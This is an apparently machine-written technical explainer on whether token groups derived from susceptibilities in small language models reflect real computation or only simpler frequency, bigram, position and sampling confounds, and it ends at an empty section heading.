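# Testing susceptibility-based token groups for n-gram, frequency and position confounds

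## What are token groups derived from susceptibilities, and what is the doubt about them?

A susceptibility measures how one part of a neural network responds when the data behind it changes slightly. For a language model, researchers can compute a susceptibility for every part of the network and each of many thousands of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in running text. Tokens with similar susceptibilities across the network form groups. Researchers at the research organisation Timaeus, who developed the method, read these groups as signs of the model's internal organisation, because the model probably handles two tokens in the same way if they provoke the same pattern of responses. But the groups might record little more than how common a token is, what comes immediately before it, or how far into the text it appears.

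### What a language model predicts

A language model works through text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of blank space. At each point it has a context $x$, the text so far, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. Training adjusts the model's weights $w$, the millions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token $y$ that really does come next gets a high probability. The per-token loss scores each prediction:

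$$\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y|x,w)$$

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The population loss, $L(w)$, is the average loss over all the data.

Each group consists of tokens in context. A token in context, written $(x,y)$, is one occurrence of a token together with the text before it. Two commas in different sentences therefore count separately and may fall into different groups.

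The models here are transformers, and the components studied are their attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the context to the current one. Some heads have recognisable functions. A previous-token head moves information from the token immediately before the current one. An induction head works with previous-token heads to continue repetitions. If "the cat" occurred earlier and the text has now reached "the" again, the induction head raises the probability of "cat". Researchers can follow such heads as they form by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps of training.

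Much of next-token prediction can be done with simple token statistics. Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, bigram statistics are the frequencies of adjacent pairs, and n-gram statistics are the frequencies of runs of $n$ tokens. A model that used only bigram statistics would predict "York" after "New".

### From a change in the data to a number

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantity that measures which heads would respond, and in which direction, if one token in context became slightly more common in the data. Computing it does not require retraining a model.

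They write the changed data as a mixture, $q_h = (1-h)q + hq'$, where $q$ is the original distribution, $q'$ is what gets mixed in, and $h$ is how much of it. In place of a single set of weights they consider a spread of weight settings, in which settings with a lower loss are more probable. They then choose some quantity $\phi(w)$ that depends on the weights, which they call an observable, and ask how fast its average over the spread moves as $h$ leaves zero:

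$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L]$$

Here $n\beta$ sets how strongly the spread favours low loss, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the mixed-in data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality comes from differentiating the probability of a weight setting $w$, which is proportional to a fixed prior times $e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}$, where $L^h$ is the loss on the changed data. Differentiating the exponential gives a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, and differentiating the normalising constant gives the product of averages that makes the result a covariance. So the response to a change in the data can be calculated from fluctuations that occur without any change.

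Physicists use the same identity to predict how a material would react to a magnetic field from its thermal fluctuations alone. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simulated magnet on a 20-by-20 grid, split in half by a wall with one small gap. They measure how the spin at one site in the left half covaries with the total spin of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the site's own half can be 25 times as large as with the other half, or more. The covariances alone are enough to identify which side of the wall the site is on, and the hope is that tokens and attention heads can be grouped in the same way.

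To get one number per token and head, Baker and colleagues let the mixed-in data be a single token in context and tie the observable to a single component $C$:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big], \qquad \phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,[L(w) - L(w^*)]$$

The symbol $w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $u$ for all the weights outside the component. The factor $\delta(u-u^*)$ clamps the outside weights at their trained values, so $\phi_C$ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only head $C$ moves. The difference $\ell_{xy}-L$ is the loss on one token relative to the average loss. The susceptibility measures whether disturbances of a head that hurt the model in general also hurt this prediction in particular. A token's susceptibility vector in a given context lists its susceptibilities, one per head.

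### Sampling and signs

Nobody can average over all possible weights, so the estimate uses weights near the trained ones. The local distribution is proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on a finite sample of text and $\gamma$ is the strength of a tether to the starting point. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws from it. As *Patterning* (2026) puts it in brief, SGLD is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The sampler starts at the trained weights, computes a downhill step on a small random batch of text, adds a random kick, and repeats, recording the weights along the way. For each head there is a separate run in which only that head's weights move. Baker and colleagues used four independent chains of 100 draws for their per-token values, with $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$, so each number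 rests on about 400 draws.

Their estimator is an average of products minus a product of averages, but the two averages in that product come from different runs. The head's average, of $\phi_C$, comes from draws in which only that head moves, while the token's average, of $\ell_{xy}-L$, comes from draws in which all the weights move. Their product is one number for the head times one number for the token. Once the heads are on a common scale, this product shifts every entry in a token's vector by much the same amount, which carries no information about which head does what.

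Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of the values. A negative value means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also make $y$ less probable after $x$, so the head seems to support the prediction. They call this expressing. A positive value means that such changes make $y$ more probable, as if the head had been lowering its probability. They call this suppressing. The values average to zero over the data by construction, and the analyses also subtract each head's mean, so the sign is relative to a typical token. A positive value may simply mean that the prediction depends on this head less than most predictions do.

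### Groups seen in a plot

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked for groups by eye. Their model is an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. It has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, including computer code, legal opinions, patents and emails, which gave 260,000 vectors of 16 numbers. They put the 16 columns on a common scale and plotted the vectors with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a page and keeps neighbours together as far as possible.

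They then coloured each point by its token pattern, a category fixed in advance. At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape with coloured stripes. Its long axis follows the average response across all heads, and this direction accounts for 95.19% of the variance in the vectors. Word endings lie along one side and induction patterns along the other. Blank-space tokens form a fin that juts out, and tokens further along it have more blanks before them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stripes arise because overlapping but distinct sets of heads handle each pattern, and that the fin reflects machinery for counting spaces.

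How much the stripes can support depends on how the eight patterns are defined. Five of them depend on the token $y$ alone:

- word start (a space followed by letters)
- spacing
- delimiter (brackets and the like)
- formatting
- numeric

Word end and word part also depend on the token after $y$, which the model has not seen when it makes its prediction. Only the induction pattern depends on earlier text. A pair of tokens counts as induction only if it repeats a pair from earlier in the same context, the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general, and neither token is on a short list of very common tokens. So most of the colouring amounts to colouring by token identity. The transformer never receives $y$ as an input, but $y$ enters every susceptibility through the loss, so susceptibilities should sort tokens by identity to some extent whatever the heads are doing.

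Because UMAP distorts large distances, Wang and colleagues redrew the plot with very different neighbourhood sizes and disregarded any feature that did not appear in every version. Three more models trained from different random starting points gave plots with broadly the same layout. The researchers also drew the plot at four checkpoints. The stripes had barely begun to form at the earliest one, step 900, which is the end of the stage in which this model learns common bigrams.

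### Groups found by an algorithm

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens with a clustering procedure instead of drawing boundaries on a plot by eye. They also moved to a larger model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and again used attention heads as components. Their sampler was a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. They ran four chains of 100 draws, with 55 steps between draws, and set $n\beta=3$, compared with 30 in the earlier work.

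The procedure starts from a table with one row per token in context and one column per head. It shifts and rescales each column to have mean zero and variance one, because some heads give much larger numbers than others. It then shifts each row to have mean zero. A row of $(-2,-1,-3)$ becomes $(0,1,-1)$, which removes the overall level and keeps the differences between heads. Gordon and colleagues describe this as equivalent to removing the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. That is right to the extent that this direction is uniform across heads, as Baker and colleagues found in the small model. The earlier plot differs because it keeps the overall level, which forms its long axis. If Pythia-14M resembles the small model, the clusters come from a small part of the original variance.

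Next comes a graph. Each token in context is a node, and edges join it to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of an edge between points $a$ and $b$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{\sigma_a\sigma_b}\right)$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the distance from $a$ to its 45th neighbour. Two points that are exactly each other's 45th neighbour get a weight of about 0.37, whether they lie in a crowded region or a sparse one. The graph therefore keeps track of who is near whom and largely forgets how near.

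A cluster is a set of nodes with low conductance. Conductance is the weight of the edges that leave the set divided by the total edge weight at its members (or at the nodes outside it, if that is smaller). For example, if the total weight at the members is 1,000 and 150 of it is on edges that leave the set, the conductance is 0.15. A value near zero means the set is well separated, and a value near one means it has hardly any internal cohesion.

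There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the algorithm searches outward from single nodes using personalised PageRank. A random walk starts at a randomly chosen seed node and moves along edges at random, with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of jumping back to the seed. The algorithm ranks nodes by how much time the walk spends at them, using an approximation that confines the walk to roughly 10,000 nodes. It then considers the top two nodes, the top three and so on, and keeps the set with the lowest conductance.

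Most seeds fall in the dense middle of the cloud, where there is no boundary to find, so the best stretch includes nearly every node the walk reached. When the best stretch covers more than 99% of the reached nodes, the algorithm treats it as part of this main body, records no cluster, and removes all the reached nodes from the unvisited list. If the best stretch has fewer than 20 members, the algorithm discards the seed as an isolated point. It records any other stretch as a cluster and removes its members from the unvisited list. The loop stops when fewer than 0.1% of the nodes remain unvisited.

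This procedure returned 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each one, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. The clusters range from prepositions to HTML tags, and some separate different uses of the same token. For example, an opening bracket in a function call and an opening bracket before a multiple-choice option fall in different clusters. Gordon and colleagues take this split to suggest "different computational mechanisms".

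The procedure accepts clusters based on their size. The steps and settings they list include no upper limit on conductance and no comparison with the clusters the same procedure would return from a point cloud without structure. They report that the results are robust to reasonable changes in settings, but acknowledge that other settings could move the cluster boundaries.

### Three accounts of a group

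Gordon and colleagues' central question is whether the geometry reflects the computational role of tokens "or merely their surface identity". Their evidence is that one token can appear in several clusters and one cluster can hold several tokens. This is good evidence that identity doesn't fully explain the groups, but it leaves explanations other than computational role. For example, the bracket in "f(" might be in its group because the model represents the passage as mathematics and a function as about to take its argument, or only because the previous token is a single letter. Three accounts of any such group need to be distinguished.

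(a) *The group is an artefact of measurement scale or noise.* Row-centring removes a token's average response but does not rescale what is left, so a token with a strong response sits far from a token with the same profile but a weaker response, and groups could form by response strength. Noise could also create groups, because every token is scored on the same few hundred draws of the weights. Tokens whose losses vary together across those draws will get similar errors, and could form a tight group even if their true responses were zero. The sampling temperature matters too. In Elliott and Murfet's magnet, the ratio that revealed the wall falls back towards one near the critical temperature, even though the wall is still there. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood and that successive draws are correlated.

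A natural check on whether susceptibilities are reproducible is to measure them twice. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. Truong used a small network that learns modular addition, disturbed the training of each checkpoint in three independent continuations, and compared the variation within checkpoints to the variation between them. The responses were highly reproducible, but they were of a different kind, so this result does not carry over to susceptibilities, although the experimental design would.

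(b) *The group reflects a real but simple mechanism.* On this account, the measurement is sound and the heads do respond alike, but they respond to a token's frequency, the token or two before it, or its position in the sequence. The bracket group would be genuine, and "bracket after a single letter" would describe it as well as "function call" does. We would still learn something true about the model, since n-gram prediction is a large part of what small language models do, but we would not have discovered anything more elaborate.

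(c) *The group reflects computation that uses more of the context.* The heads respond alike because the predictions use text further back, or a combination of cues that no short run of tokens contains. Induction is the clearest candidate, since its definition requires an earlier occurrence and excludes common bigrams. Closing an HTML tag is another, because the name after "</" depends on which tag was opened earlier.

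A group that is an artefact should dissolve or change its membership under fresh sampling or a different scaling. A group that rests on simple statistics should persist under those changes, but should not stand apart from other tokens that share those statistics. Only a group that rests on wider context should pass both tests. Frequency, the preceding token and position are confounds, simpler properties that could produce the group without the mechanism claimed for it. One way to deal with a confound is to use a null model, a procedure that generates the results to expect if only the simpler property were at work, such as shuffling text so that it keeps its bigrams and little else. Another way is to use a matched control, a token in context that shares the confounds with a member of the group but lacks the property the group is supposed to show.

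The same account need not hold for all 510 clusters, or even for all the members of one. Gordon and colleagues' theory of why clusters form does not help decide between (b) and (c) either. In their theory, each cluster comes from modes, which are regularities in which continuations follow which contexts, and a common bigram is one such regularity.

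## How can frequency, word pairs and position enter a susceptibility vector?

In the formula for a susceptibility, the head's observable $\phi_C$ and the overall loss $L$ are the same for every token in context, and only the per-token loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ differs. So frequency, the preceding token and position can affect a token's vector only by changing how its loss varies as the sampler moves the weights. A constant difference in loss has no effect, because adding a constant to one variable in a covariance leaves the covariance unchanged. For example, a token with a loss of 6 and a token with a loss of 1 get the same vector if their losses rise and fall together by the same amounts.

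### Surprise and the length of a vector

A language model ends by computing one score $z_k$, a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the loss on the token $y$ that really comes next is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{xy}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

This is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot vector of $y$, which has a 1 in the place of $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is

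$$(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k^2$$

The wrong tokens have a total probability of $1-p_y$. The sum of their squared probabilities is $(1-p_y)^2$ if one wrong token has all of that probability, and close to zero if it is spread thinly over thousands of tokens. The length of the gradient therefore lies between $1-p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$.

If the model gave $y$ a probability of 0.9, the length is between 0.10 and 0.14. If it gave $y$ a probability of 0.01, the length is between 0.99 and 1.40. A small change of the same size in the logits can therefore move the loss on the surprising token 7 to 14 times as far, and any covariance with that loss can grow in proportion. The length only limits the response, because a head might barely affect the logits in that context, or might move them in a direction that doesn't change this loss.

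The head's observable $\phi_C$ is itself a loss, which complicates this. Elliott and Murfet expand the covariance in powers of $1/(n\beta)$, and the leading term multiplies the gradient of the observable by the gradient of the token's loss. For $\phi_C$ this term vanishes because the trained weights are at a minimum, where $\phi_C$ has no gradient. Moving the head's weights in either direction raises the overall loss, so a token's loss that rises in one direction and falls in the other has no net correlation with it. Two kinds of term survive at the next order. One multiplies the gradient of the token's loss by the asymmetry of the minimum, meaning how much steeper the overall loss is on one side. The other depends on the curvature of the token's own loss.

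Elliott and Murfet set the curvature term aside as carrying no structural information, because it averages to zero over the data. But it need not be zero for any single token, so it could still separate tokens. With respect to the logits, the total curvature is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at most 0.19 when $p_y = 0.9$. When $p_y = 0.01$, it can be anything from 0.02, if one wrong token has the other 0.99, to nearly 1. The remaining curvature comes from the logits' nonlinear dependence on the weights and is multiplied by the gradient above. Every term therefore shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1. A token that the model predicts with near certainty at all the sampled weights has almost no response of its own, whichever heads produce that prediction.

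Rare tokens will tend to have longer vectors because they are more often surprising. But surprise depends on a token's probability in context, so a rare token can have a short vector and a common token a long one. The end of a rare word, for example, is often easy to predict once the word has begun. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone would show hardly any effect of this kind. If the most common token made up 5% of the text, its gradient would have a length of at least 0.95, and no token's gradient could be longer than 1.41. Lengths differ more once the model has learned to predict some tokens confidently.

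Frequency also has a more direct route. The sampler wanders furthest in directions where the overall loss is flat, as Elliott and Murfet explain, and a token contributes to the overall loss in proportion to how often it occurs. A change of weights that affects only one rare token is therefore nearly free, and the loss on that token can fluctuate widely. The tether to the trained weights limits this. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, the variance of the sampled weights is roughly

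$$\frac{1}{n\beta\lambda+\gamma}$$

With the published settings, $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$ for the small model, the tether outweighs the loss wherever $\lambda$ is below 10. For Pythia-14M, with $n\beta=3$, the threshold is 100. Below these thresholds, the weights fluctuate about as much along a direction that matters for a rare token as along one that matters for a common token.

Baker and colleagues report that susceptibilities have very little correlation with per-token loss. This rules out a simple relationship in which higher loss means higher susceptibility, but surprise could still determine the size of each response, because susceptibilities can be positive or negative. For example, if surprising tokens had values of $+5$ and $-5$ and predictable tokens had values of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, the correlation with loss could be zero. Correlating the length of the susceptibility vector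 with $1-p_y$ would test for this effect.

### What a model that saw only one token back would give

Suppose that every set of weights the sampler visits predicts the next token from the last token of the context alone. Take two occurrences of the same pair, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y)$, where $x$ and $x'$ end in the same token. Then

$$\ell_{xy}(w)=\ell_{x'y}(w)\quad\text{for every sampled } w$$

The covariance uses the same function of $w$ for both occurrences, so they have the same susceptibility for every head. All occurrences of a bigram would therefore have identical vectors, however different the earlier text. This holds exactly even with few draws, provided that both occurrences use the same draws. Putting the heads on a common scale and centring the rows cannot separate the occurrences, because identical vectors stay identical under both steps.

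A cloud of points from such a model would consist of one dot per bigram. Any sufficiently common bigram would then look like an extremely tight group, with no mechanism behind it except a table of word pairs. (The clustering procedure of Gordon and colleagues would actually miss a perfectly isolated dot. Its random walk would never leave the dot, so the best stretch would include every node reached, which is the procedure's criterion for discarding a stretch as main body.)

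The spread within a bigram therefore carries the information about wider context, and differences between bigrams are not enough. Baker and colleagues found tokens whose susceptibilities fall into two clumps. In scientific papers, susceptibilities for head 0:0 (the first head of the first layer) are positive for "to" as an English word and negative for "to" in the LaTeX command for an arrow. A model that sees only the preceding token could produce both clumps, because the command has a backslash before "to" and the English sentence does not. Their other example is harder to explain with token pairs. On posts from Hacker News, susceptibilities for head 1:7 are positive for the slash in web addresses and negative for the slash in expressions like "saving/committing". Many different tokens can precede either kind of slash, so no single pair explains a clump. A table of pairs could still separate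 the clumps if the tokens that come before slashes in addresses rarely come before slashes in prose.

In a real model, some of the spread within a bigram will be sampling error. The losses on two occurrences no longer match at every draw, and a few hundred draws give only a rough estimate of how their difference covaries with the head. Truong objects that susceptibilities come with no independent continuation of training whose variability could be used for comparison. Independent sets of sampling chains could partly fill that role. Let $d_1$ be the difference between the vectors of two occurrences estimated from one set of chains, and $d_2$ the same difference estimated from another. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the average of $d_1\cdot d_2$ is the squared length of the true difference. A positive result would show that the model's response depends on something besides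 the last token, but not what it depends on. The candidates include the token before the last one and the position in the sequence.

### How position gets into the covariance

Let $k$ be the number of tokens in the context and $m_k(w)$ the average loss on all tokens with that much context. The loss on one token is then $m_k(w)$ plus a remainder $r_{xy}(w)$, and the susceptibility splits in the same way:

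$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\, m_k - L]\;-\;\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\, r_{xy}]$$

The left-hand term is the average response of head $C$ at position $k$, so it shifts every token at that position by the same amount. Baker and colleagues give each of the 1,023 possible context lengths equal weight, so the shifts cancel when averaged over positions, but not at any one position.

For position to affect a susceptibility, the sensitivity of the loss to a head has to change with position. A loss that falls as the context grows isn't enough, because a constant difference in loss between positions drops out of the covariance. Induction heads, for example, have nothing to copy at the second token of a document and plenty to copy at the nine-hundredth, so disturbing them should hurt late predictions more than early ones. Position can also act through surprise, because a model with more context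 is often more confident.

Baker and colleagues measured this dependence in the small model, averaging susceptibilities by context length over 160 contexts from each of 13 datasets. Values generally rise with length, and they rise fastest in heads 1:0 to 1:5, from about the tenth token onwards. These are six of the eight heads in the second layer, and earlier ablation work linked them mainly to n-grams, including n-grams with gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest that longer contexts contain more recognisable repeats, which these heads tend to suppress. If so, position is a proxy for content, but it would still influence how the tokens are grouped.

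Row-centring removes such a shift only if it is equal across heads. Suppose that moving from early to late positions raised the six heads by one unit each and did not change the other ten. After centring, the six would be up by 0.625 and the ten down by 0.375. The token would still move 1.94 units, compared with 2.45 before centring, so most of the effect of position would remain.

### Modes, and why the theory expects bigram groups

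Gordon and colleagues explain groups in terms of modes, a construction they take from Chen and Murfet. They start with a table that has one column for each context $x$, one row for each token $y$, and the true probability $q(y|x)$ in each cell. They scale each column by the square root of the context's frequency, then use singular value decomposition to write the scaled table as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

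Any token in context can then be described by its propensities $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$. Each one is the loading of $x$ on context pattern $\alpha$ times the loading of $y$ on continuation pattern $\beta$. The susceptibility vector is a weighted sum,

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. The propensities depend only on the data, and the responses depend on the model. If $y$ follows $x$ for much the same reasons as $y'$ follows $x'$, the propensities are close and so, according to Gordon and colleagues, are the vectors.

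Their worked example has three equally common contexts, all of which can be pictured as ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the context $x_C$, a newline always follows $x_N$, and either can follow the ambiguous context $x_E$. If the odds in $x_E$ are even, the table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & \tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & 1 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

with the capital in the top row and the newline in the bottom row. Dividing by $\sqrt3$ to allow for the frequencies and decomposing gives two modes. Mode 1 has singular value 0.71 and equal loadings on all three contexts and both continuations, so it amounts to "something follows a full stop". Mode 2 has singular value 0.58 and contrasts capital with newline. Its context pattern is positive on $x_C$, negative on $x_N$ and zero on $x_E$. The zero remains whatever the odds in the ambiguous context, which has nothing to contribute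 to the contrast. Multiplying out the loadings gives these propensities:

| Token in context | $s_{11}$ | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ | $s_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital after $x_C$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| newline after $x_N$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| capital after $x_E$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| newline after $x_E$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the model's input is only the full stop. The three contexts then give it the same input, so its responses $\chi_{21}$ and $\chi_{22}$ are zero and the last two columns no longer matter. The two capitals get one vector and the two newlines get another, as the bigram argument requires. Capitals and newlines remain separated because $s_{12}$ depends only on $y$.

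This matters for the clusters that prompted the example. In Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues found several clusters of capitalised words after full stops and one mostly of newlines after full stops. They describe the model as understanding two ways a text can continue after a sentence. But the two kinds of cluster differ in $y$, and a model that used only the full stop as context would separate them too. Evidence for the contrast mode would have to come from tokens with the same continuation. One example would be finding that newlines that the earlier text made likely have different vectors from newlines where it left both continuations plausible.

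The simplest mode is what Gordon and colleagues call an absolute bigram, where the context fully determines the continuation. If contexts are one token long, and $v$ always follows $u$ and never follows anything else, then the column for $u$ and the row for $v$ have a single non-zero cell, where they cross. The decomposition splits this cell off as its own mode, with singular value $\sqrt{q(u)}$, and the pair has a non-zero propensity only on that mode. The propensity is $1/\sqrt{q(u)}$, which grows as $u$ gets rarer and equals 100 for a token that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text. The model's response to the mode contains a factor of $\sqrt{q(u)}$ that exactly cancels the $1/\sqrt{q(u)}$, so the change to modes adds no frequency effect of its own.

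So under this theory, a group consisting of one bigram is the cleanest case, not an error. But the theory can't show that a group reflects anything richer, because the decomposition is an identity that holds for every model, including one that is only a table of word pairs. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that the real modes of text are unavailable, since computing them would require the full distribution $q(y|x)$. The match between a cluster and a mode is therefore a hypothesis in each case.

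### The direction that all heads share

In the small model, the heads' susceptibilities vary largely together. Wang and colleagues report that the first principal component of the susceptibility vectors holds 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. Baker and colleagues analysed the layers separately and found that it held 95.34% in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, with uniform loadings across heads. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 components of Pythia-14M and found that the first principal component held 71% of the variance.

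Baker and colleagues interpret this direction as word segmentation, because word endings, induction patterns and right brackets tend to have positive values on it while word starts and spaces tend to have negative ones. Their estimator suggests a duller contribution, because it takes the head's average and the token's average from different runs. With $f=\ell_{xy}-L$, this adds to the entry for head $C$ a shift of

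$$k_C\big(\langle f\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle f\rangle_C\big)$$

where $k_C$ is the average rise in overall loss in the head's own run, "all" marks the run in which every weight moves, and the subscript $C$ marks the run in which only that head moves. If moving one head changes $f$ much less than moving the whole network does, this shift would give a large first component with uniform loadings, even if the heads had nothing else in common. Recomputing the vectors with both averages taken from the head's own run would show how much of the 95% comes from this term.

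A comparison by Gordon and colleagues is another reason not to read too much into the shared direction. They repeated the measurement on Pythia-14M with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so that the overall loss no longer influenced which weights the sampler visited. The first component's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%. Heads therefore agree even when the weights are disturbed without regard to the loss, and the effect of sampling by loss appears in the finer differences between heads.

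That is a good reason to remove the shared direction before looking for groups. Row-centring does this to the extent that the loadings are uniform. If the first component differs from an exactly uniform direction by an angle $\theta$, a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of its variance remains after centring. Even with a cosine of 0.98, which most people would call uniform, 4% remains. In Pythia-14M that would be 2.8% of the total variance, a modest addition to the 29% in the other components. In the small model it would be 3.8%, nearly as much as the 4.8% in the other components combined.

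Centring can also increase the share of variance that comes from noise. Suppose sampling error is independent across heads and makes up 1% of the total variance before centring. If the loadings were uniform, it would make up about 3% of the variance left after centring in Pythia-14M, about a fifth in the small model at the end of training, and about four-fifths in the small model at step 900.

Centring does not remove differences of scale between tokens. Doubling $(-2,-1,-3)$ gives $(-4,-2,-6)$, and the centred versions are $(0,1,-1)$ and $(0,2,-2)$, which still differ by a factor of two. Dividing each column by its standard deviation does not remove these differences either. Elliott and Murfet show that this step exactly cancels an unknown scale factor that the estimate leaves on each head, but it does not cancel a scale factor on each token. A token with a response of strength 1 is 0.9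 away from a token with the same profile at strength 0.1. A third token with the opposite profile at strength 0.1 is only 0.2 away from the weak one. The nearest-neighbour graph would therefore link the two weak tokens, which have opposite profiles, before it linked the two that share a profile.

Dividing each vector by its length would remove differences in strength, but strength should be measured as distance from the vector of a token whose loss never changes, which is not zero. By definition, that token's susceptibility for head $C$ is $\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C, L]$, and putting a constant loss through the same estimator and preprocessing would locate its vector. Dividing by the distance from this point would bring together tokens that share a profile, but it would also magnify the noise in the weakest ones. The comparison should therefore leave out tokens whose distance is no larger than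 the disagreement between independent chains.

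## When do language models learn unigram and bigram statistics, and what follows for early groups?

Very early in training, language models learn which tokens and token pairs are common. This gives a way to test the simplest explanation of a token group, which is that it rests only on common bigrams. If it does, the group should be able to form as soon as the model has learned those bigrams. A group that forms much later probably depends on something else. The strength of this test depends on when models learn n-grams and whether they ever finish learning them.

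### Which n-grams come first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues found their clusters in the smallest of these, Pythia-14M. Belrose and colleagues counted the unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, generated text from each table of counts, and computed the loss of successive checkpoints on that text. The bigram text matches the Pile's bigram frequencies but has no other structure. The loss on it equals the entropy of the table, which is the lowest average loss possible, plus a term for how far the model's predictions are from the table's. A falling loss therefore means that the model's predictions are getting closer to the table's.

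The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as one would expect once a model starts to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacks. After that it fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a text's statistics from the text itself. In the smaller models, the loss seemed to rise again late in training.

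In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on real text five times, each from a different random seed. They saved 222 checkpoints from each run and recorded the loss on a million unseen tokens in context. After 100 steps, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the tokens the models generated. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions came closest to those of a unigram table around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram tables, in that order. The five models agreed with one another most when they were closest to the unigram table, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that models have learned anything complicated.

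Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) conducted the broadest study of this order in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately. These included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network). They correlated the models' log-probabilities with n-gram log-probabilities for about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams.

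It is well established that language models learn unigram statistics before bigram statistics, but not when they learn each. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that Pythia matches bigrams and trigrams most closely around step 1,000, which is about when Belrose and colleagues found a temporary peak in the loss on bigram text. The two measures differ, because a model can rank real words much as a bigram table would and still do badly on text that has only bigram structure. A Pythia step also covers about 2 million tokens, compared with about 33,000 in Chang and colleagues' runs, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia and 33 million in their runs.

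### Simple statistics remain important

Michaelov and colleagues also tested how well three simple properties predict the log-probability a model assigns to each word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. When the influence of frequency peaked, these properties together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below half, even in the largest models.

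Michaelov and colleagues found that trained models give common words more probability than 5-gram statistics predict, and that smaller models rely more on frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single internal direction in Pythia comes to encode unigram frequencies within a few thousand training steps, and that fully trained Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all have such a direction. Using a late checkpoint therefore does not rule out a frequency confound, especially in a model as small as Pythia-14M.

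These percentages do not apply to susceptibilities, because they describe how the level of the loss differs between words, and those differences do not affect susceptibilities. The test words came from ordinary sentences with no capitals after the first word, so the study has little bearing on the brackets, HTML tags and blank spaces that make up many of the published groups. Also, because n-gram probabilities help predict real text, even the predictions of a model that used the whole context perfectly would correlate with them.

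### Learning times of single tokens

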